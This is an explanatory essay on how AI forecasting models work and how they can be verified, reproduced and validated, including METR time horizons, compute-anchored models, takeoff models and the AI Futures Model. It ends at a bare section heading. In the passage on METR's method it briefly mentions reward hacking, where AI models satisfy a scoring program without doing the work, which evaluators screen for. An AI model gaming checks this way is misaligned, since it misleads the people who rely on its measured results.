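# Validating and auditing the forecasting models used in AI policy

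## How AI forecasting models work and what validation means

An AI forecasting model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer program, that uses measurements and assumptions about artificial intelligence to estimate how it will develop. Some models estimate how much computing power developers will use to train their systems. Others estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as being able to do all of a software engineer's work, or how fast progress will be once AI systems carry out AI research themselves. The research institute Epoch AI, the evaluation group METR, the forecasting group AI Futures Project and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy produce most of these models. Civil servants, legislators and their advisers read the forecasts because laws and budgets take years to prepare and the technology changes within months.

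AI forecasting models can produce forecasts or projections. A forecast gives probabilities for what people will observe, such as a 50% chance that a given milestone arrives by 2030. A projection describes what would happen under certain conditions, such as spending on chips continuing to grow at its present rate. Events can refute a forecast, but a projection may go untested if its conditions never come about.

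### Extending a trend

The simplest models fit a curve to past measurements and continue it. For AI the favoured measurement is the time horizon, which METR introduced: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, it follows

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, T the doubling time and t the time elapsed. The horizon reaches a threshold H* after

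t = T · log₂(H*/H₀).

Three numbers go in (a starting horizon, a doubling time and a threshold) and a date comes out.

One example is AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and forecasters from the firm FutureSearch supplied its dates in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months and Lifland at 10 years.

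Both men counted working time, at 2,000 hours per year, so Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or just under ten doublings, which takes about 45 months. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours is an 80,000-fold increase, or a little over sixteen doublings, which takes about 73 months. Starting from March 2025, the curve reaches the two thresholds at the end of 2028 and in the spring of 2031. A threshold eighty times longer adds only 28 months because the curve is exponential.

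Lifland and Jurkovic's published medians for this method were earlier, both in 2027. This is partly because each gave a probability of 40% or more to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Such growth would shorten the 45 months to about 29 and the 73 months to about 37. The forecasters also assumed that AI tools would speed up research on the way to the milestone. Smaller corrections added about four months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

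Lifland placed more weight on the pair's other method, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores and projected that AI would match the best humans, given eight hours per task, some time in 2026. They then listed what would still separate such a system from a superhuman coder and estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several connected projects, 1.7 for the specialised skills of AI companies, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything overlooked. These total about 42 months. The simulation shortens the gaps as AI assistance grows, though the forecasters later found a coding error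 in this step. The resulting median forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028.

The two methods rely on measurement to different degrees. METR's data constrain the starting horizon well and the doubling time roughly. No comparable data constrain the threshold or the six months for missing feedback. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

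### Comparing computing power with a requirement

Compute-anchored models track the resources used to build AI systems rather than the systems' abilities. The modeller assumes that a certain amount of computation would be enough to train the desired kind of system, then estimates how fast developers are approaching that amount and when they will reach it. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers.

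A raw count of operations misses the fact that better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Modellers therefore use effective compute: training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Tom Davidson, who built a large model on this quantity in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, gives the example that one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. For the largest training run at any moment,

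effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

so the growth rates of the three factors add up.

The model that made this approach well known is now mainly of historical interest. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, using biological comparisons that gave the work its nickname, Bio Anchors. These anchors ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to that performed by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She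 combined these estimates with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets to reach a median arrival date of 2050, and warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

The basic calculation is easy to reproduce. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Davidson's median estimate of the requirement, with 2020 algorithms, was 10^36 FLOP, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, roughly the average pace Davidson expected from human investment alone, the gap closes in 26 years, around 2046. At a full order of magnitude a year, it closes in 13 years, around 2033. The forecast date depends on the requirement and the growth rate, and only the growth rate can be observed before the event. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, concludes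 that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up against those of her challengers, but that her headline date was about twenty years too late.

Even the observable part is uncertain, because researchers have to infer software efficiency from how much computation successive models need to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that relaxing some of the assumptions in that inference could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better training data, or from a handful of algorithmic changes that help mainly in very large training runs. If it comes from those algorithmic changes, software efficiency cannot be defined as a single multiplier for every run, because the gain varies with scale.

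### Feeding automation back into research

Trend and compute models can treat AI progress as something that happens at a rate set from outside. Models of takeoff, the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up further AI progress, make the rate depend on the level already reached. Most of them use a growth law from economics, associated with Charles Jones:

S′ = R · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is its increase per year, R is the amount of research effort, and β is a number for how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing S′ by S gives the growth rate, R/S^β, which falls as S rises if effort stays constant. For example, if β is 0.5 and software has become a hundred times more efficient, the same effort produces a tenth of the former growth rate. Effort has to keep increasing to hold the growth rate steady.

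If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. They duplicate some of each other's work, so effort rises less than proportionally, as S^λ with λ below 1. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next, and slows down if r is below 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a tenfold gain in software raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.6. With the two values swapped, the growth rate falls by the same factor. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* builds on this condition and adds the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to physical limits on software efficiency. As software nears those limits, returns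 worsen and acceleration ends.

Full automation does not arrive overnight, so a usable model must also cover the years when AI does part of the work. The most compact treatment is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, with eight parameters. A fraction f of research tasks is open to automation, and human researchers concentrate on the rest, so their effective labour is L/(1−f). At f = 0.5 they get through twice as much, and at f = 0.99 a hundred times as much. Research effort combines this labour with compute C:

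R = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, at a speed v. Near full automation, effort is therefore proportional to S^(αv), and acceleration sustains itself only if αv > β. In Kwa's parameter ranges, αv never exceeds about 0.23 and β never drops below 0.3, so software progress cannot keep accelerating on its own. His median forecast still has AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032, because he assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He describes the parameter values as "basically educated guesses".

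Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is older and broader. He defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the three production functions at the model's core, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each function combines capital, labour and effective compute at a given level of automation, and includes a parameter for how easily one input can replace another. Their output in each time step determines how much capital, compute and automation is available in the next.

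Davidson built up his estimate in stages. His best guess was that the final AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% AI, or four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible to him. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year without any help from AI, takeoff lasts 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail raised that to 12 years, and letting partial automation accelerate research and economic growth lowered it to 5. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The median takeoff lasted about 3 years, with a tenth of runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years before the figure he quotes for Cotra's model with the same compute requirements. The online description of the model gives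 2045 and 3.6 years instead, so citations of the Full Takeoff Model need to specify the version.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, goes further into economics and has three modules. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of labour tasks that AI can perform. The third converts automated labour into economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. In the second module, the automated share stays at its initial level until effective compute comes within a set distance of the requirement for full automation, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If that distance is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in compute automates another quarter of the tasks that were not automated at the start.

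In GATE, a single benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise the present value of consumption, with no competing companies or conflicting governments. An optional extension lets the planner undervalue research, but by default the economy invests optimally, and the results are projections under that condition. Epoch AI offers the model as a sandbox for exploring scenarios and lists what it leaves out, including data as an input, productivity growth outside AI, and any variation in algorithmic gains with scale.

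The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 to replace the AI 2027 models, combines all three approaches and has 33 parameters. It has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers. To estimate when this will happen, the modellers extrapolate time horizons against effective compute and work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The AI Futures Project describes this use of time horizons as an anchor in a later update. In the second stage, AI also acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs short of compute.

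Whether progress keeps accelerating in the final stage depends on a quantity related to r. If each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of research taste, improvements in taste alone make progress ever faster. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the simulations meet this condition. The forecast dates change with the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

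### Where the models have reached policy

The clearest trace of this work in law is the premise of compute-anchored models that training compute is a workable guide to ability. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the rules on systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of 2025 uses the same figure to define the models it covers. None of the three texts cites a timeline forecast, and any influence of Cotra's or Davidson's results on the thresholds is an assumption. The thresholds also count physical operations, not effective compute, so as algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level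 of ability with training runs that fall further below them.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about thirty governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, used trend extrapolation. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on Epoch AI's data and stated that if recent trends continued, developers would train some models with about 100 times the computation of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026, and about 10,000 times by 2030. Ministers and officials had the report at the Paris AI summit the following month, but there is no record of what they did because of it.

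Scenario papers written for governments also use quantities from forecasting models, usually without the probabilities attached. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote a set of AI futures for policymakers and published its method. Its staff took their expectations about scaling from Epoch AI and their account of risks from the International AI Safety Report, and they exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 team. They described possible futures using nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, and condensed the possible combinations of answers into roughly ten archetypes. The British government used a similar technique, morphological analysis, for its own scenarios of AI in 2030. CFG's account does not show that any government acted on its scenarios.

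### The COVID-19 comparison

Epidemiologists faced the same demands in 2020, with far more at stake from week to week, and their experience is the best-documented test of how to check models that governments are already using. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model projecting that 2.2 million people in the United States would die if the government took no action. According to the Wilson Center's *Prediction and Modeling in a Crisis*, the *New York Times* credited the model with prompting the first comprehensive federal recommendations. Governments did act, so the projection's condition never held, and critics later attacked the model's code and assumptions.

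The other case is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public project that collected, time-stamped, combined and scored forecasts from many teams in one format. It addressed officials' lack of a common standard for choosing among models. The White House relied on models from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, while groups at Columbia University and the University of Pennsylvania influenced state and local decisions.

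The parallel with AI has limits. Health authorities counted deaths continuously, so the Hub could check a four-week forecast within a month and repeat the check for every state each week. An AI milestone such as the Automated Coder happens at most once. Epidemiologists also had a century of theory about how infections spread, whereas the law linking compute to automated research is a few years old and borrowed from growth economics.

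### Four checks and their limits

People often call a model "validated" if someone has looked it over. The word covers four different activities, and a model can pass one while failing another.

Verification means checking that the code matches its description, without comparing its results to the real world. Lifland and Jurkovic found a verification failure when they discovered that their program interpolated the speed-up from AI assistance differently from how their text described it. This would have been a failure even if the forecast had come true.

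Reproduction means rerunning the same code on the same inputs and getting the published result. When a simulation uses random draws, the results only need to match within a set tolerance. Lifland warned that his medians, each from 5,000 simulated futures, were not precise to within a month or two, so a rerun with a median six weeks from his would still reproduce the result.

Replication means reaching a result again with independently written code, other methods or new data. Disciplines disagree on which activity to call reproduction and which to call replication, so the definition matters more than the label. Kwa's eight-parameter model partially replicates the AI Futures Model. He wrote separate code, dropped time horizons and concluded that the larger model's findings were fairly robust to simplification. But he took his parameter values from other timelines models and from "asking around",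 so the two models could agree because they share the same wrong guesses.

Validation is checking how well a model's output matches the world for a stated use. The use matters because a curve fitted to past time horizons may estimate next year's horizon well but be a poor guide to when human programming will end. Evidence that it works for the first use is weak evidence that it works for the second. Validation also needs data that the modeller did not use to build the model. Because Epoch AI sets GATE's initial share of automated tasks to make the model match today's ratio of compute spending to economic output, that match does not test the model.

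Researchers have long disputed how much validation can establish. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They focused on models of groundwater and similar systems that governments relied on for decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. They used "verify" in its everyday sense of establishing truth, which is stricter than the programmer's sense above.

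Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, every component is known and a proof is possible. A natural system is open because the modeller knows its inputs incompletely and outside influences can always intervene. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction came true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model may make the same prediction. Two errors may cancel, and several different models may fit the same observations equally well. Agreement with observation can therefore only confirm a model to a degree, which rises with the number and variety of the observations but never amounts to proof.

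The AI 2027 curves, for example, start at a time horizon of 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. After one year, the horizon is about 95 minutes on the exponential curve and about 115 on the superexponential one. This difference is well within the margin of error for measuring time horizons, so an observation of 100 minutes would have matched both. Yet the two curves reach a time horizon of 10 years three years apart. After two years they are at about 10 hours and 38 hours, and measurements can begin to distinguish them. A match in the first year is therefore good evidence for the early part of the curve, which the two versions share, but almost none for the later part, on which the forecast depends.

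An AI economy is at least as open a system as an aquifer. Laws, wars, chip supply and the decisions of a few companies all affect it but lie outside the model's equations, and publishing a forecast may change what those companies do. Some models are still better than others. Oreskes and her co-authors argued that models are most useful for challenging existing beliefs and showing which parts of a system need further study, and a model can do both without being true.

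Takeoff models are hard to confirm, even partially, with past data. Kwa wrote that he would ideally test his model on data from before 2026, but that this was probably not feasible because the model is mainly about the effect of automation, and AI had automated very little research before 2025. He proposed measuring the model's inputs separately, through randomised trials of how much AI speeds up researchers, repeated over several years, comparisons of older and newer systems on the same work, and a yearly count of the tasks that AI has taken over. Such studies can measure the current value of f and how fast it is rising. The exponents α and β are harder to measure, since their effect at 99% automation only becomes visible once AI is doing 99% of the work.

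## Choosing and measuring the quantity to be predicted

How well a forecasting model can be checked depends on what it predicts. A good target has frequent outcomes that people agree on, and weekly COVID-19 deaths come close. The most important milestones in AI forecasting lack these properties, so modellers rely on substitutes such as the time horizon. Much of the dispute about AI forecasts is about how good those substitutes are.

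### Deaths and cases

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams to forecast how many deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. A team covering all fifty states submitted 200 forecasts a week and more than 10,000 in a year. The Hub compared the forecasts with death counts that Johns Hopkins University gathered from health departments.

The death counts were also flawed. On 14 April 2020, New York City added more than 3,700 people whom doctors presumed to have died of the disease without a test. In February 2021, Ohio's health department found about 4,000 deaths that it had failed to report and added most of them within a few days. The epidemic in Ohio was receding, so a forecast that was right about the epidemic missed the reported number by thousands. In August 2020, the British government began counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test, which cut the national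 total by more than 5,000. Anyone scoring a forecast had to decide which version of the data to use.

Reported cases were a worse target because the number depended on who took a test. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated from blood samples collected in spring 2020 that infections at ten sites were 6 to 24 times the number of reported cases. Testing then expanded, so the same number of infections produced more reported cases. From late 2021, home tests had the opposite effect because most people never reported the results. A model could therefore predict infections correctly and reported cases incorrectly, or the reverse.

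### What AI forecasters can check against

AI targets range from quarterly accounts to events that can happen only once.

| Target | How often an outcome arrives | Main difficulty in reading it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths by state | Weekly | Late reports and changed definitions |
| COVID-19 cases by state | Weekly | Changes in testing |
| Benchmark score | At each major model release | Tests become too easy, and developers train on similar tasks |
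| Time horizon | Whenever METR measures a new model | Wide error margins and a changing set of tasks |
| Largest training run | A few times a year at most | Developers rarely publish the figure |
| Company revenue | Quarterly for listed companies | Private companies choose their own definitions |
| Automated Coder | Once | The definition rests on a hypothetical choice |
| Takeoff | Once | Nobody measures its start or its end |

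Revenue is the easiest AI forecasting target to check. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. Private companies often quote "annualised" revenue instead, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and they differ on whether to count sales through cloud partners in full. Revenue also depends on prices and competition, so a model that forecasts revenue well could still be wrong about what AI systems can do.

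The Automated Coder is close to what policymakers want to know, but its definition depends on whether a company would rather lose its human programmers or its AI programmers. No company is likely to test this by removing either group, so judges would have to rely on surveys or executives' statements. Takeoff is even harder to measure because Davidson dates its start by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, which no statistical office tracks.

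Forecasters therefore track a quantity that changes every few months and assume it is linked to the milestone. The time horizon is the most influential of these intermediate targets.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Its researchers had found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it.

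METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result automatically. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with two and a half using the ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically received about four human attempts, and that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

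Next, the AI model attempts every task six times, with tools but no human help. Staff check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success p to the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α reflects how able the model is, and β how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, the right-hand side equals zero, so t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon, the left-hand side is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter than t₅₀.

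The two points can be far apart, as they were for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quoted METR's first results for the model as time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of about 5.5 implies a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 27% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

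A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the AI works, and AI agents usually finish much faster than people. A 50% horizon refers to the average success rate across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hired had no prior knowledge of the projects, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the code would need less time.

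### How firm the numbers are

In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that readers overstate its precision. The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters, so a gain on long tasks can tilt it and lower the 80% point. Horizons are about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

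METR assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted the results of held-out tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially over time. But GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from this range, where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

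METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis and treated the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

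Revisions to the task set can change the estimated trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes although the model had not changed, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

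A change of this size matters to a forecast. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder was about ten doublings from the starting point. Ten doublings take 54 months at 165 days each and 43 months at 131, so METR's choice of tasks shifts the forecast by 11 months. Like the health departments' death counts, the time horizon needs a version number, and anyone who registers a forecast of it should say which version will settle it.

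### Models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026, the tests had become almost too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated at more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data barely constrain the upper end of the curve relating success to task length. Measurements this imprecise also can't show whether growth is superexponential.

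Commenters on a forum post titled *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above the existing trend at 50% success but close to it at 80%. The 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together. One commenter noted that some METR staff suspected measurement noise in the 50% figures for recent models.

In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the time-horizon chart "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The replacement came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons* had reported almost the same rate for the models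 of 2024 and 2025, with a fall in the rate expected in 2026 or 2027.

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR's raters still saw progress on this task, placing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

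Tasks whose results people must rate are closer to the work that takeoff models assume AI will automate, but they are harder to use as a forecasting target. Rating is slow, raters can disagree, and a rating such as "borderline above the bar" cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters have a reasonably firm trend for tasks that a computer can check, but only a handful of observations for the rest.

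### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR measures only some models, and only on its own tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many school and aptitude tests, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability:

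probability of a correct answer = σ(a · (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The method can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common, provided other models' results link the tests. Epoch fixes the scale of the mathematics index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, to match the ECI.

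The objection is that such a scale has no natural unit. A score of 150 does not mean 15% more ability than a score of 130, because the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a step also depends partly on the formula. With the slope parameter a set to 1, a model gains one unit by rising from 50% to 73% on a benchmark, and another by rising from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal only because Epoch assumed a logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and make one gain larger than the other. This would barely change the ranking of the models, but it could change whether progress appears to have doubled in speed.

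Benchmark designers aim new benchmarks at tasks that current models can almost do. If they change how they choose tasks, the trend in an index built from these benchmarks can change even if models keep improving at the same rate.

Time horizons have a unit that anyone can understand, though Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty either. ECI rises in a roughly straight line while time horizons curve steeply upward, but the two charts look similar when Epoch's analysts plot the logarithm of the horizon. Both show faster progress since 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates that the trend for these models is two to three times as fast as for earlier ones. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems,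 because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train on them directly. A fourth index, built from unusual machine-learning puzzles that give the model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Are the horizons thirty times too long?

In November 2026, the writer and investor Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their models perform on work inside the companies with the horizons the same models should have on METR's scale. He found that the benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was off by factors of 111 and 114.

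Naam also compared the companies' figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes for the two companies. The matched ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer test, because the best model available may belong to another company, and the larger ratios would then also reflect differences between companies' models.

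OpenAI's own publications support the direction of Naam's claim. *Research acceleration* (2026), a post the company published in November, reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives some of the results. Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours or a little more. Naam's 80% horizon of 12 minutes is consistent with this if success falls off slowly as tasks get longer.

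Other statements by OpenAI sound far more impressive. In September, under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI had published figures supporting horizons of days, two hours and 12 minutes. These are the lengths of tasks the system can complete sometimes, about half the time and reliably, respectively.

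The best reply to Naam is that he compares different tasks under different definitions. Employees' requests are often vague, and some are impossible, which is among the objections Naam himself lists and answers. Such flawed requests distort the 80% horizon, the measure he chose, more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, a model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On GPT-5's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, but the 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to about 90. If 20% or more of requests are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

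The human baselines may differ too. If a company measures task length by how long its own staff would take, the same task counts as shorter than it would on METR's scale, which lowers the company's measured horizon. The benchmark horizons are also uncertain. Naam used horizons that he and others inferred from ECI scores, not METR's measurements of these models. The 26.7-hour figure is above the 16 hours up to which METR considered its older suite reliable, so the conversion from ECI scores has little data to support it in that range.

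These points don't eliminate the gap. The internal tasks are closer to the work that forecasts of automated research are about, and anyone who replies that they are messier concedes much of Naam's point. The evidence supports a substantial gap at high reliability, but not any particular estimate of its size.

The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 3.6 months each would delay a milestone by about a year and a half. A widening gap would delay it by more. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. But the trend implies only about one doubling in those four months, and the measurement uncertainty is about that large. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR's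 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

### When developers do not publish their compute

Compute-anchored models depend on the size of training runs, which should be easy to observe, since developers know how many chips they used and for how long. OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for anyone to calculate its training compute. In 2023 it withheld the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and most leading developers now do the same. Outside analysts have to estimate it:

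training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Suppose analysts conclude from news reports that a developer used 50,000 to 100,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and that the run achieved 30% to 50% of that speed. The run then used between 8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of almost sevenfold, and could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the uncertainty about the starting point alone moves a forecast date by more than a year and a half.

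That error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute a transformative system needs. A subtler error affects the growth rate. If modellers underestimate the compute used to build an AI model by a factor of three, they attribute the missing factor to better algorithms. Their estimate of total past progress stays the same, but their forecast changes, because money and chip supply limit compute while research effort drives algorithmic progress. A forecasting model that attributes too much progress to algorithms will predict that progress continues at nearly the same pace after spending on chips slows down.

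When a model's training compute is unknown, some analysts estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Using these estimates to show that compute predicts performance is circular, because they already assume that relationship. Only figures from developers can solve this problem. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their training compute for regulators, but not to publish it, so officials may be able to check compute-based forecasting models that outside researchers cannot.

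## Checking the code and reproducing the published result

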